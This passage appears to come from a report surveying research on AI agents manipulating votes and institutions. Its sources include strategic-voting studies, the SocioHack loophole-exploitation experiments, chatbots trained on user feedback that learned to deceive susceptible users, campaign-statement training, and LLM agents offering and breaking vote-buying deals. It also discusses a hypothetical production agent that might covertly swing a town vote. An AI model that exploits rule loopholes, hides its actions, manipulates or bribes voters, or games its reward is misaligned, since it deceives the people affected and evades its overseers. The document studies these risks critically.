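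The formal bribery problem is whether someone can make a candidate win by changing at most *k* votes. Rothe observes in *Preference Aggregation by Voting* that no reasonable rule is immune, because a briber who can change enough votes always succeeds. In a two-way vote, each changed ballot shifts the margin by two, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A side that trails by 100 votes therefore needs 101 invented voters to win but only 51 bribed ones. Where AI agents vote on people's behalf, the briber might pay those agents instead of people.

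### How far hard calculations protect a vote

Because most rules allow strategic voting, researchers have looked for rules under which a false ballot that would benefit the voter is too hard to find. Conitzer and Walsh trace this idea to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who assumed that one voter knows all the other ballots and wants a particular candidate to win.

For many rules the task is easy. The voter puts their favourite candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can be put there without overtaking the favourite. In the Borda example, an A-voter puts A first and tries B second, but B would win, so the voter tries C second instead, and A wins. This method works for the Borda count, plurality voting (where the candidate with the most first places wins) and several other rules.

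For some other rules the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the computation growing extremely fast as the number of candidates increases. One is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Another is Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores.

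This hardness protects real votes less than it seems to, because it concerns only the worst cases. A rule can be extremely hard to manipulate in some elections and easy to manipulate in most. An agent only needs to find a ballot that works in the particular election it wants to influence.

Most real votes also have few candidates. Five candidates allow 120 different rankings, so a computer can try them all. Ten allow about 3.6 million, which an ordinary computer can still handle easily. Trying every ranking becomes hopeless only at around 20 candidates, which allow more than two billion billion. Hardness of this kind might deter someone working by hand, but it doesn't protect a town council's votes against software.

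### Whether machines find such moves

Trying every ballot requires knowing how everyone else will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested what machines can learn with less information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes to vote in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting rules.

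Each network was told how much its voter valued each candidate and given one piece of partial information, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes or the winner of each head-to-head contest. The researchers calculated which ballots would serve the voter best, then trained the network to pick one of them. They measured the average gain over honest voting as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates.

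The networks learned to exploit the Borda count easily. With two of the three methods of generating voters' preferences, sufficiently large networks learned to exploit all eight rules when given only the head-to-head results, though the gains varied enormously. The networks also gained from manipulating Nanson's rule, even though finding a successful manipulation of it is NP-hard.

Networks with partial information had little success exploiting instant-runoff voting, even though a voter with full information could gain quite a lot by doing so. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which resolves cycles by ignoring the narrowest result in each. When the researchers placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional political map, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating their votes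 under either rule.

The choice of rule therefore matters, and so does what a voting body reveals before the vote. Under instant-runoff voting, a network told only who would win if everyone voted honestly achieved 30 to 40% of the gains available to a fully informed voter. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information gave the network almost no benefit or led it to do worse than if it had voted honestly. But the researchers rewarded the networks for finding the best ballot, so the results are evidence of their capability to vote strategically but not of their propensity to do so.

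Language models might find such ballots by reasoning, without special training. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. The model receives a preference ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties, and returns a ballot. A program called an oracle tries every possible ballot beforehand to determine whether a false one would produce a result the model's ranking places higher, and which ballots are best. Such a false ballot exists in exactly half of the elections. The other half are used to measure how often a model misreports its ranking when it has nothing to gain.

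Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published the design without any language-model results. They did calculate how often a ballot picked at random would improve the result for the voter, in the elections where improvement is possible:

| Rule | Random ballots that improve the result |
|---|---|
| Borda count | 12.8% |
| Approval voting (approve any number of candidates) | 18.7% |
| Copeland (one point per head-to-head win, half per tie) | 21.7% |
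| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |

A model has to beat these figures before its successes count as evidence of strategic reasoning. The figures are highest for instant runoff and lowest for Borda, unlike the pattern Holliday and colleagues found, because they cover only elections in which some false ballot helps the voter, and they measure how often a random ballot succeeds rather than how well a model learns to manipulate. When no false ballot helps, a random choice still differs from the honest ballot about 93% of the time, so a model that misreports nearly that often would be guessing.

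The benchmark's four prompts would measure capability more than propensity. One asks the model to vote by its true preferences, one tells it to get the best possible winner, and one asks it to act as an expert and find the best ballot. The remaining prompt reminds the model that honest voting is important, then asks it to vote. A model that still misreported its preferences under that prompt would show some tendency to do so unasked. But the benchmark has no neutral prompt that gives the model a stake in the result and leaves the choice of ballot open, as in the bottling agent's situation.

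Evidence from real language models comes from a related problem. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that use ranked lists to match participants with one another. When the agents knew everyone's preferences and the number of places, those that misreported their own preferences under the Boston mechanism, a common procedure, got partners they preferred. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, misreporting often left agents worse off, even when they should have been able to gain by it.

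Those agents could exploit a simple rule but often miscalculated under a harder one. This weakness is unlikely to last for small votes, since an agent that can write and run a short program can do what the oracle does. The agent needs to notice that the rule matters and know roughly how the others will vote, and it can then search for a way to exploit the rule. Finding a manipulation that works is therefore less of a barrier here than it is for persuasion.

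### Where a single ballot matters

One voter almost never decides a large election. In a choice between two options, a single ballot decides the result when the other voters split evenly. If each of them votes by tossing a fair coin, that happens 37.5% of the time with four other voters, about 18% with 20, and about 0.8% with 10,000. Even the last figure is high, because it assumes a perfectly balanced electorate. If each of the 10,000 has a 52% chance of voting yes, they split evenly about once in 380,000 elections.

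Strategic voting by a single agent is therefore a concern for committees, boards and small online communities, but hardly for national elections. Controlling the agenda or adding candidates doesn't depend on a close count in the same way, but it requires access to the procedure. A clerk's assistant may have that access in a council, whereas electoral law usually fixes the question and timetable of a national vote well in advance. Fake voters can matter at any scale if nobody checks their identities.

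These limits would change if people let AI systems vote for them. In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) proposes "voting avatars", agents that follow debates and vote on each citizen's behalf. Grandi sees them as a remedy for low participation, such as the 8% turnout in a Madrid vote on renovating a city square. A central authority authenticates each avatar, which prevents an agent from inventing voters. In Grandi's short story about a citizen named Sylvia, owners can also switch their avatars' strategic voting on or off.

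An avatar that misreports because its owner switched this setting on is working as intended. It would fit the bottling agent scenario only if the false ballot served a target the owner didn't know about. Strategic avatars could still make voting less equal. According to Conitzer and Walsh, one drawback of strategic voting is that less informed voters cast less effective ballots, and people without a capable agent would be in the same position.

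Misreporting by many avatars at once is a larger concern than misreporting by one. Holliday and colleagues studied one strategic voter at a time and left coalitions for later work. If thousands of avatars run on copies of one model, they may misreport in the same direction without communicating, and together they could decide a vote that no single ballot would change. The Borda table suggests that this could also backfire, because when all three A-voters bury B, it helps C.

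Avatars would be easier to audit than human voters because nobody else can see a human voter's true preferences. An avatar needs some record of what its owner wants, so an auditor could compare its ballots with that record and look for a pattern in the differences. A small council could also check its agenda by having members rank all the options before anyone fixes the order of votes, so that the clerk can look for a cycle in the majority's preferences. But a member who expects this check, or an agent advising that member, could gain by misreporting the member's ranking.

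## Training experiments in which reward depends on people or institutions

The networks that learned to cast strategic ballots had help that the bottling agent would not have: researchers had already worked out the best ballot for each election. Experiments come closer to the agent's situation when researchers give a model a task and a score, don't mention loopholes or manipulation, and see which behaviours become more frequent during training. The score depends on an institution's rules in some of these experiments and on simulated or real people in others.

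### Seventy-two rule systems

A regulation resembles a reward function because it specifies measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but only partly states its purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that exploit gaps in reward functions would also exploit gaps in regulations. They call it "societal hacking" when a model trained by reinforcement learning finds strategies that comply with an institution's rules but defeat their purpose.

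They built a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack, in three sets:

- The Historical set has 32 environments based on real regulations with loopholes that people found and regulators later tried to close. The researchers removed the later amendments from the rules and kept them as an answer key.
- The Synthetic set has 20 environments. A language model wrote them around known types of loophole, and human annotators checked that each loophole was discoverable but not obvious.
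- The Fictional set moves those 20 environments to invented worlds, such as magical academies and interstellar alliances, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

The Historical set includes US rules on share trading by company insiders and a bankruptcy manoeuvre called the Texas two-step. *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists other tasks, such as securing mining rights on the ocean floor, maximising credit-card rewards and raising a school district's revenue. Neither the newsletter nor the paper, including its appendix, describes an environment with an election, a referendum or a council vote.

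Two of the ten loophole types behind the Synthetic set resemble tactics in the town vote. One is an eligibility exploit, such as opening several accounts to get around a per-applicant limit. The other is collusion, where actors coordinate although the rules assume they act independently. Inventing a dozen residents to take part in an online consultation would involve both.

### How the training rewards a loophole

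In one Historical environment, the model plans an airline journey. It earns one point for every dollar saved on the fare and 50 points for reaching the destination. The prompt contains the background, the model's role, the task, the scoring criteria and a list of constraints, but not the list of actions the simulator recognises or the rules for how each action changes the situation.

The model writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then acts as the simulator. It identifies which of the listed actions the plan contains, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The model writes six plans in each round, and each plan receives a reward R:

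R = η + q if η is above 0, and R = 0 otherwise.

The first term, η, is 0 if the plan is malformed or breaks a listed constraint. It is 0.5 if the plan is valid but doesn't beat the best score so far, and 1 if it does. The second term, q, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how the plan's score ranks among that round's valid plans.

As an invented example, suppose the best score so far is 300, and q is 1 for the top plan in a round and 0.5 for one in the middle. A valid plan that scores 340 and comes top receives 1 + 1 = 2. A valid plan that scores 250 and comes in the middle receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A plan that would have scored 900 by breaking a constraint receives nothing. Training then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.

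This formula mentions neither loopholes nor the purpose of the rules. It gives no reward to a plan that breaks a written rule and the highest reward to a plan that sets a new record without breaking one. The design therefore favours following the wording of the rules from the start, and whether the model also respects their purpose depends on which plans score well.

After each round, a language model writes a patch for each successful loophole strategy, a new constraint that forbids it. The patch goes into the next prompt, so a plan that earned a record score in one round may earn nothing in the next. The main experiment ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans per environment. The prompts never included the real amendments, only the patches written in response to the model's own plans.

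A growing list of patches could lead a model to look for loopholes, even with no instruction to do so in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same model the growing list without training the model further. The model found fewer of the historical loopholes than when it wrote all 60 plans at once with no patches added, so the list alone doesn't explain the results.

### What the models found

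The main measure is recall, the share of amendments in the answer key that match at least one of the model's strategies. A strategy matches an amendment if it exploits the weakness that the amendment closes. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. All four methods in the table were allowed the same number of plans.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
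|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot sampling, no further training | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, no further training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the Historical set, reinforcement learning recovered 61.25% of the amendments, 7.5 percentage points more than one-shot sampling. In the airline environment, which has ten amendments, a gap of that size would be less than one amendment. Training also raised the share of strategies that matched a real amendment, from 84% with one-shot sampling to 91%.

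Reinforcement learning's advantage in recall didn't carry over to the other sets. It was about level with evolutionary search on the Synthetic set and did worse than one-shot sampling on the Fictional set. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that little is left to find once a method has discovered the planted loopholes, whereas a real regulation has several weaknesses that interact.

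For the bottling agent, the one-shot result matters more than the gain from training. A model that had not been trained on these rules or asked to find loopholes still rediscovered more than half of the historical loopholes when it tried to score highly. An agent could therefore notice a gap in a consultation's rules even if the company had not trained it on local politics.

Memory may explain part of this, because the historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model had probably read similar text. But the model also found 60.6% of the loopholes in the invented worlds with one-shot sampling, so it can't depend entirely on remembering real cases. Those loopholes may have been easier to find, though, because annotators had made sure that someone could discover them.

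The airline plan, for example, recommends hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. It also recommends taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final stop, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings. The plan matches nine of the ten later amendments.

The advice on frequent-flyer accounts helps the traveller avoid detection, although the prompt doesn't ask for secrecy. Covertness emerged because detection could reduce the score, since the prompt states that the airline can suspend accounts or confiscate miles. An agent in the town would have a similar reason to hide its part in the campaign if residents would vote no once they knew about it.

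In the environment based on US drug-patent law, the model's strategies roughly followed the history of reform, though Liu and colleagues call this order a tendency rather than a rule. The first patch closed a loophole that Congress had closed in 2003. Some later patches resembled a restriction that followed from a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and others resembled proposals that Congress had not enacted by 2026.

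Training on one set of rules also helped with others. On the Synthetic and Fictional sets, the best version of the model trained only on the Historical set beat models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 percentage points. If this transfer extends further, an agent trained to get the most out of billing rules might also become better at exploiting the rules of a consultation, but these experiments did not test that.

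Four other open-weight models, trained the same way, recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments. All of them found loopholes, but none matched what Qwen3-30B-A3B achieved without extra training. The choice of model therefore made at least as much difference as the training did.

Clark calls the results "totally unsurprising", because he regards the tasks as tests of capability with some moral greyness added. That description is fair, since the prompt tells the model to pursue a high score and saving money on a flight isn't very wrong. The results show that a model finds gaps in rules while pursuing a score, but they don't show that it would exploit a gap when its operators would clearly object.

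### Refusals, penalties and patches

Liu and colleagues also asked the model directly to hack the system and find a loophole, and it often refused. When they presented the task as earning points, it almost never refused, although its plans exploited loopholes. It refused much more often in the Synthetic environments than in the Fictional ones, although the loopholes were the same. The refusals seem to depend more on harmful or realistic wording than on what the plan would do.

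This makes GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's cancer-cure test less reassuring, because the test question stated the harm outright. A production planner would get a request for more bottles, which would look nothing like a request to deceive residents.

The researchers then asked the model to flag which of the loopholes found during training were exploitative. It flagged 37% on average. It was more reliable when a strategy raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, and it tended to miss strategies that relied on ambiguous procedures or on how institutions interact. An agenda that puts votes in an order that suits the agent would probably fall into the second group. A company that relies on a copy of the same model to check its agent's plans could therefore miss most of the exploitative ones.

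Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the scoring criteria by factors of up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but left overall recall mostly unchanged. The reward formula may be part of the reason, because it uses the rank of a plan's score and whether the score beats the record. A plan that still scores highest after a penalty grows keeps its rank. The result doesn't show that large penalties would have as little effect if the reward counted the points themselves.

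Changes to the training process also helped only slightly. In three high-stakes environments, the most effective defence, which made the model's writing less random, reduced recall from 0.70 to 0.57. It also made the plans less varied, and training depends on variety to find good plans of any kind.

The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments to see whether patching would eventually work. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later plans kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed only enough to satisfy the wording of the patch. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many patches that banned the visible behaviour but left the underlying weakness in place.

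A town could make the same mistake. If its council discounted comments from accounts less than a month old, an agent could open its accounts a month earlier. Checking commenters against the electoral roll would fix the underlying weakness. Still, even shallow patches helped somewhat in the experiment, because some of the later plans earned low scores. A town that keeps correcting its rules may limit what an agent gains without stopping it from trying.

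The same process could help people who write rules. Liu and colleagues propose running this kind of training against a draft regulation before it takes effect and having human experts check every reported loophole. *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is also optimistic that legal tools can keep up with systems that find loopholes better than humans can, provided institutions prepare. But Clark expects automated systems to exploit so many existing policy processes that the effect amounts to a denial-of-service attack on institutions.

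### How far to trust the simulation

Language models ran the simulated institutions and decided which strategies matched real amendments. People checked both. In a sample of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments, the automated judge agreed with the final human label on 93. The task wasn't easy for people either, since the two annotators who labelled each pair agreed on 83% of them.

Some of the errors gave the model too much credit. In one, the judge recorded a match for a plan that removed pre-ticked consent boxes, as the amendment required. Other errors gave the model too little credit, as when the judge missed a drug company's plan to profit from settlements that the amendment banned.

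Annotators also checked how the simulator had converted plans into actions, and they judged the conversion reasonable in 90% of their labels. But a model could have learned to raise its score by tailoring plans to the simulator instead of exploiting the rules. To test for this, the researchers showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, and much of its accuracy depended on which plan came first.

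Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies target the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. This is suggestive, but training can select for a behaviour without enabling the model to predict or explain its success. The overlap with real amendments is better evidence, because the simulator didn't use the answer key to set rewards.

The researchers describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage. They didn't test closed frontier models or agents that use tools over many steps. Each plan was a single piece of text. Nobody carried the plans out, and no official or resident could respond to them.

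### Training on users' reactions

Training can also reward a system for changing people. A recommender scored on clicks can learn what its users like, or it can change its users, or the mix of people who stay, in ways that make its predictions easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied such changes in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it later receives, for example by changing its users.

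A designer might try to prevent this by rewarding only immediate results, so that the system gains nothing from how users behave later. Krueger and colleagues showed that this can fail if the designer adds an outer loop that compares several versions of a system and keeps the ones that perform well. The outer loop tends to keep versions that change their users in ways that improve later performance. In their toy model of content recommendation, systems trained with a strong outer loop improved their performance by shifting the user population.

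They called such an incentive hidden because the designer's stated objective didn't contain it. To counter it, they moved the learning systems between groups of users during training, so that a system didn't benefit from the changes it had caused. The experiments were small and didn't involve language or politics, but they showed that the training procedure, as well as the goal, can create an incentive to change people.

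Later experiments replaced these toy learners with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, in settings including therapy-like conversations, travel booking and political questions. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so won approval. In one conversation, a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

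They then made only 2% of the users susceptible to manipulation. The chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Anyone who tested them on ordinary users would see almost nothing wrong. The researchers also tried safety training and filtering out harmful answers, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

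Targeting of this kind would matter in a close vote. If 2% of 5,000 voters are susceptible, changing those 100 votes from no to yes shifts the margin by 200. But the chatbots earned approval within a conversation rather than votes, and language models played the users. Real people use engagement-driven feeds, but most of these feeds only select from posts that others have written.

### Training on simulated voters

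In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a model received the biography of a US congressional candidate and wrote a one-paragraph campaign statement. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the biography while making the text as compelling as possible.

Twenty simulated voters then chose between two statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played each voter from a short character description, such as one of Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each of two methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the statement that most voters preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the voters thought of both statements. El and Zou then tested the models on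 candidates that hadn't appeared in training.

In their abstract, El and Zou report that a 4.9% gain in vote share coincided with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, which won 54.9% of its contests against the untrained version. Its disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%. The 22.3% and 12.5% increases came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The abstract for their 2026 presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, combines the figures in the same way.

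The percentages are also relative increases from a low starting point. For Llama with text feedback, the share of statements flagged for disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, or about 13 more in every 1,000.

The word "disinformation" is too strong for what the researchers measured. They asked another model, GPT-4o, whether a statement introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the prompt. This test would flag a true figure that the trained model remembered from its earlier training but miss a false claim without a number. When people checked 20 of GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with 18. That is some evidence that GPT-4o can find unsupported numbers, but little evidence about whether the statements were true.

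El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The table gives the gain in vote share, in percentage points above 50, and the relative change in statements with unsupported numbers.

| Model and method | Vote gain, character voters | Unsupported numbers | Vote gain, demographic voters | Unsupported numbers |
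|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | +22.3% | 4.0 | −12.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | +26.8% | 4.9 | +7.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | +26.2% | 5.5 | +2.0% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | +26.2% | 7.1 | +2.0% |

Every model and method produced more unsupported numbers with the first audience. The average change was about zero with the second, even though all the vote gains were larger, so winning more votes didn't require inventing more numbers. The measurements also varied between runs. In one of three runs on the Llama model with text feedback, the check flagged 5.5% of statements, within the untrained model's range of 4.4% to 5.7%.

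Populist rhetoric, measured by charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", increased more consistently. It rose for both models, with both methods and both audiences, by 6% to 12.5% with the first audience and by 14% to 24.5% with the second. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and both trained versions added that the "radical progressive left" was assaulting it. Such language may be divisive, but politicians use it openly, and it isn't necessarily deceptive.

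In the social media task, the effect of training on accuracy depended on the model. With the first audience, unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts rose by 139% or 189%, depending on the method. In Llama's posts they fell by 15% or 29%, although Llama also won more approval.

El and Zou's result looks more like a side effect of training than like an agent pursuing an ulterior goal. The researchers chose winning votes as the objective, and training toward it changed the model's style. El and Zou also point out that real voters might react differently, since they can check claims and punish a candidate for inventing them. Some companies already restrict such training. When the researchers tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job.

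### An agent that won real votes

Training an agent to win votes can also produce something that voters want. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to design a redistribution scheme for an online investment game. Each player received some money, some more than others, and could keep it or put it into a common fund. The fund grew and then went back to the players according to the scheme.

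The agent trained on simulated players whose behaviour and votes the researchers had modelled on human data. New groups of people then played the game under both the agent's scheme and one designed by humans, and a majority voted for the agent's. Its scheme compensated players who had started with less money and gave little to those who contributed only a small share of their money.

This agent optimised for human votes but did not manipulate voters. Players experienced both schemes before they voted, and the agent could only decide how to divide the money. It could not send messages, describe its rival's scheme or decide who could vote. El and Zou's models could only write text, so their training could only reward more persuasive text. If an agent could both divide money and write to voters, training would favour whichever won votes more easily, unless the designers limited it.

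A majority vote is also an imperfect measure of what is good for a group. An agent rewarded only for winning would gain from a scheme that takes money from a minority and gives it to the majority, if the majority votes for it. Koster's agent didn't settle on such a scheme, but the objective alone doesn't rule it out.

### When the vote is only a means

These experiments support the claim of discovery, because models found loopholes and chatbots found susceptible users without being told to look for either. In Liu's experiments, the models already had much of the ability before the additional training. In Williams's, the training strengthened behaviour that would be hard to notice in conversations with an average user.

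But these experiments rewarded people's responses directly. El and Zou rewarded votes, as did Koster and colleagues, while Williams and colleagues rewarded approval. None of the systems had a separate goal that winning votes or approval could serve. The bottling agent is rewarded for bottles, so it would have to work out that a vote in the autumn affects output the following year. It would learn this slowly by trial and error, because the reward arrives long after the campaign and many other things affect output in between. An agent could make the connection sooner by reasoning about the vote in advance, but these experiments don't test whether it would.

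SocioHack comes closest, because some of its environments reward money or status and leave the method open. But its simulator converts every plan into actions from a fixed list. If a model proposed lobbying the officials who write the rules, it would earn no reward for the lobbying unless lobbying was on the list. Training would then favour other plans, so the lack of political strategies in the published examples isn't evidence that models wouldn't think of them.

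The experiments also do little to test whether models would choose open or covert means. In SocioHack, the model has no manager to consult, and El and Zou's models had to write a campaign statement whether or not they had any reason to campaign. Researchers have also trained agents on social deduction games, in which a vote is a step towards winning, but the rules of those games encourage deception.

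## Simulated societies: elections and influence among AI agents

In those training experiments, the audience could approve, reject or vote, but it couldn't bargain, run for office or copy a trick that had worked. Other researchers have put many agents together and let them do all of this. Their simulations suggest four routes by which agents might come to manipulate a vote:

- Competition for office: if a position pays, agents that pursue the pay have a reason to trade favours for votes.
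- Selection of what wins: a contest or a training process keeps the messages that moved votes and discards the rest, as happened with El and Zou's campaign statements.
- Imitation of peers: one agent finds a trick and others copy it, so most of them never have to discover it.
- Direct reward for influence: developers score an agent on how much it changes what others do.

### Rewarding influence itself

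Direct reward is the easiest of these to write down. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward r with two parts:

r = αe + βc

Here e is what the agent earns in the game, c measures its influence on other agents, and α and β are their weights. To compute c, the algorithm makes two forecasts of another agent's next action. One uses the first agent's actual action, and the other averages over the actions it might have taken instead. c increases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts, a standard measure of how much they differ.

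Suppose a resident's probability of voting yes is 50% when averaged over all the messages an agent might send, and 90% after the message the agent actually sends. The agent's influence is then about 0.37. A message that lowered the probability to 10% would get the same score, so c does not depend on which result the agent promotes. It also includes no penalty for lying. An agent that also earned points through e for a yes vote would have a reason to push residents towards yes.

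The influence reward made agents more useful to one another. Jaques and colleagues tested it in two games in which agents collect apples and can each gain in the short run at the group's expense. Groups trained with the reward collected more in total than groups trained without it. In one run, the influencer learned to move only when it was heading for an apple, so other agents could read its movements as a sign of apples they couldn't see.

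Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in ways that don't help them. They argue that a message channel avoids this problem, because listeners learn only from their own earnings and will ignore unhelpful messages. But this works only if listeners repeatedly find out whether following a message was worthwhile. A resident who votes once on the bottling plant doesn't get that feedback, and may never learn that the friendly neighbour was invented.

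Agents can also come to dominate others without any reward for influence. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) programmed each agent to keep as much control as possible over its own future. Two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated when their strengths were similar, but the stronger one dominated when they were not. The pendulums had no language or votes, so this only illustrates how a struggle for control over other agents can follow from an aim that doesn't mention them.

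### Games won by a vote

In social deduction games, whether an agent reaches its goal depends partly on how the players vote. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to play a text version of the video game Among Us. One player, the imposter, secretly kills the others, the crewmates. When a player reports a body, everyone speaks twice and then votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win if they vote out the imposter or finish their tasks.

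The result of a game shows little about which messages helped win it. Sarkar and colleagues therefore polled the crewmates after every message and rewarded the speaker if the message had made other crewmates more certain of the imposter's true identity. This doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents learned to accuse suspects and give evidence.

This training selects directly for what wins, since it strengthens the messages that shift votes. It produced accurate persuasion because the researchers tied the reward to the truth. If they had rewarded the imposter for turning suspicion on somebody else, the same method would presumably have trained a skilled liar. The vote is a means to an end, as it is for the bottling agent. But every player knows from the rules that votes decide the game, so the agents don't have to discover this, and they have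 no manager to refer the matter to.

### An election for a paid job

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Hierarchical Game, in which language models can compete for office, campaign, bargain and hold power over one another.

The game starts from the public goods game, a standard experiment in economics. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and all five share it equally. An agent that contributes c tokens, when the group contributes C in total, ends the round with:

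20 − c + 1.6C/5

If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends up with 32 tokens. But a contributor gets back only 0.32 of each token it puts in. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other four contribute all of theirs ends up with 45.6, and the others get 25.6 each.

One of the five is the manager. Workers see only the total contribution, while the manager sees what each agent contributed. In every round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target 3. The group elects a manager every five rounds. The incumbent defends its record, the candidates make speeches and can send private messages to individual voters, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The incumbent can vote for itself.

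Seyedin and colleagues ran this game for 20 rounds at a time with six models. In one experiment, they put five copies of the same model in each group and gave the manager 5 extra tokens a round. The table shows private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

| Model | Offers without a salary | Offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
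| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

When the manager earned a salary, the practice spread from two of the six models to five. When holding office instead cost the manager 3 tokens a round, offers became rarer. As the payoff claim predicts, the agents put more effort into winning votes when winning was worth more. Gemini and GPT-4o looked identical until the researchers added the salary, so testing a model with nothing at stake can miss behavior that incentives would bring out.

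The agents often broke their deals. Of the deals the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward, both sides kept 18%, the voter broke 39%, and the manager broke 33%. When the manager broke a deal, the voter had presumably already voted as agreed, so about half of the traced deals may still have secured the promised vote.

Incumbents almost never lost. Groups of a single model held 27 elections and never replaced their manager. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, and in those cases Claude and Grok took the job from each other. Some agents opposed the incumbent but split their votes among other candidates. With five voters, an incumbent that votes for itself needs only one more vote if the other three back different candidates. Seyedin and colleagues don't report whether a deal ever changed who won.

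### How much weight the salary result can bear

In their prompts, the researchers gave the agents both the motive and the idea for much of this behaviour. They told each agent to maximise its own total earnings and, in games with elections, mentioned that candidates could send "private deal messages". By contrast, the bottling agent's company gives it a target for bottles and doesn't mention deals with voters.

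Some of the offers may not have been attempts to buy votes. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an explicit exchange of a vote for a reward, but three of their four sample messages propose matching contributions and don't mention a vote. In the fourth, Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward those who cooperate, as many honest candidates do. A program and a language model sorted the messages, and the researchers hadn't checked the categories against human judgement.

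The results are also noisy. Each condition had five trials according to the main text and between two and five according to the appendix, and the researchers report no measure of variance. With five trials, Grok's rate of 1.4 amounts to about seven messages in total. Two of the experiments seem to use the same set-up (five copies of a model, no manager and no communication), yet Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97% of the time. Chance probably doesn't explain why three models all rose from zero, but the size of each increase is uncertain.

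Seyedin and colleagues also told agents that the other players were human, AI, a mix of both, or of unknown type. For five of the six models, cooperation rates changed by less than five percentage points. The researchers conclude that the patterns they observed may well carry over to teams of people and AI systems. But the comparison covers how often agents contributed to the pool, not how often they offered deals, so it doesn't show that a model would try to buy a person's vote as readily as another model's.

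### Many offers, few purchases

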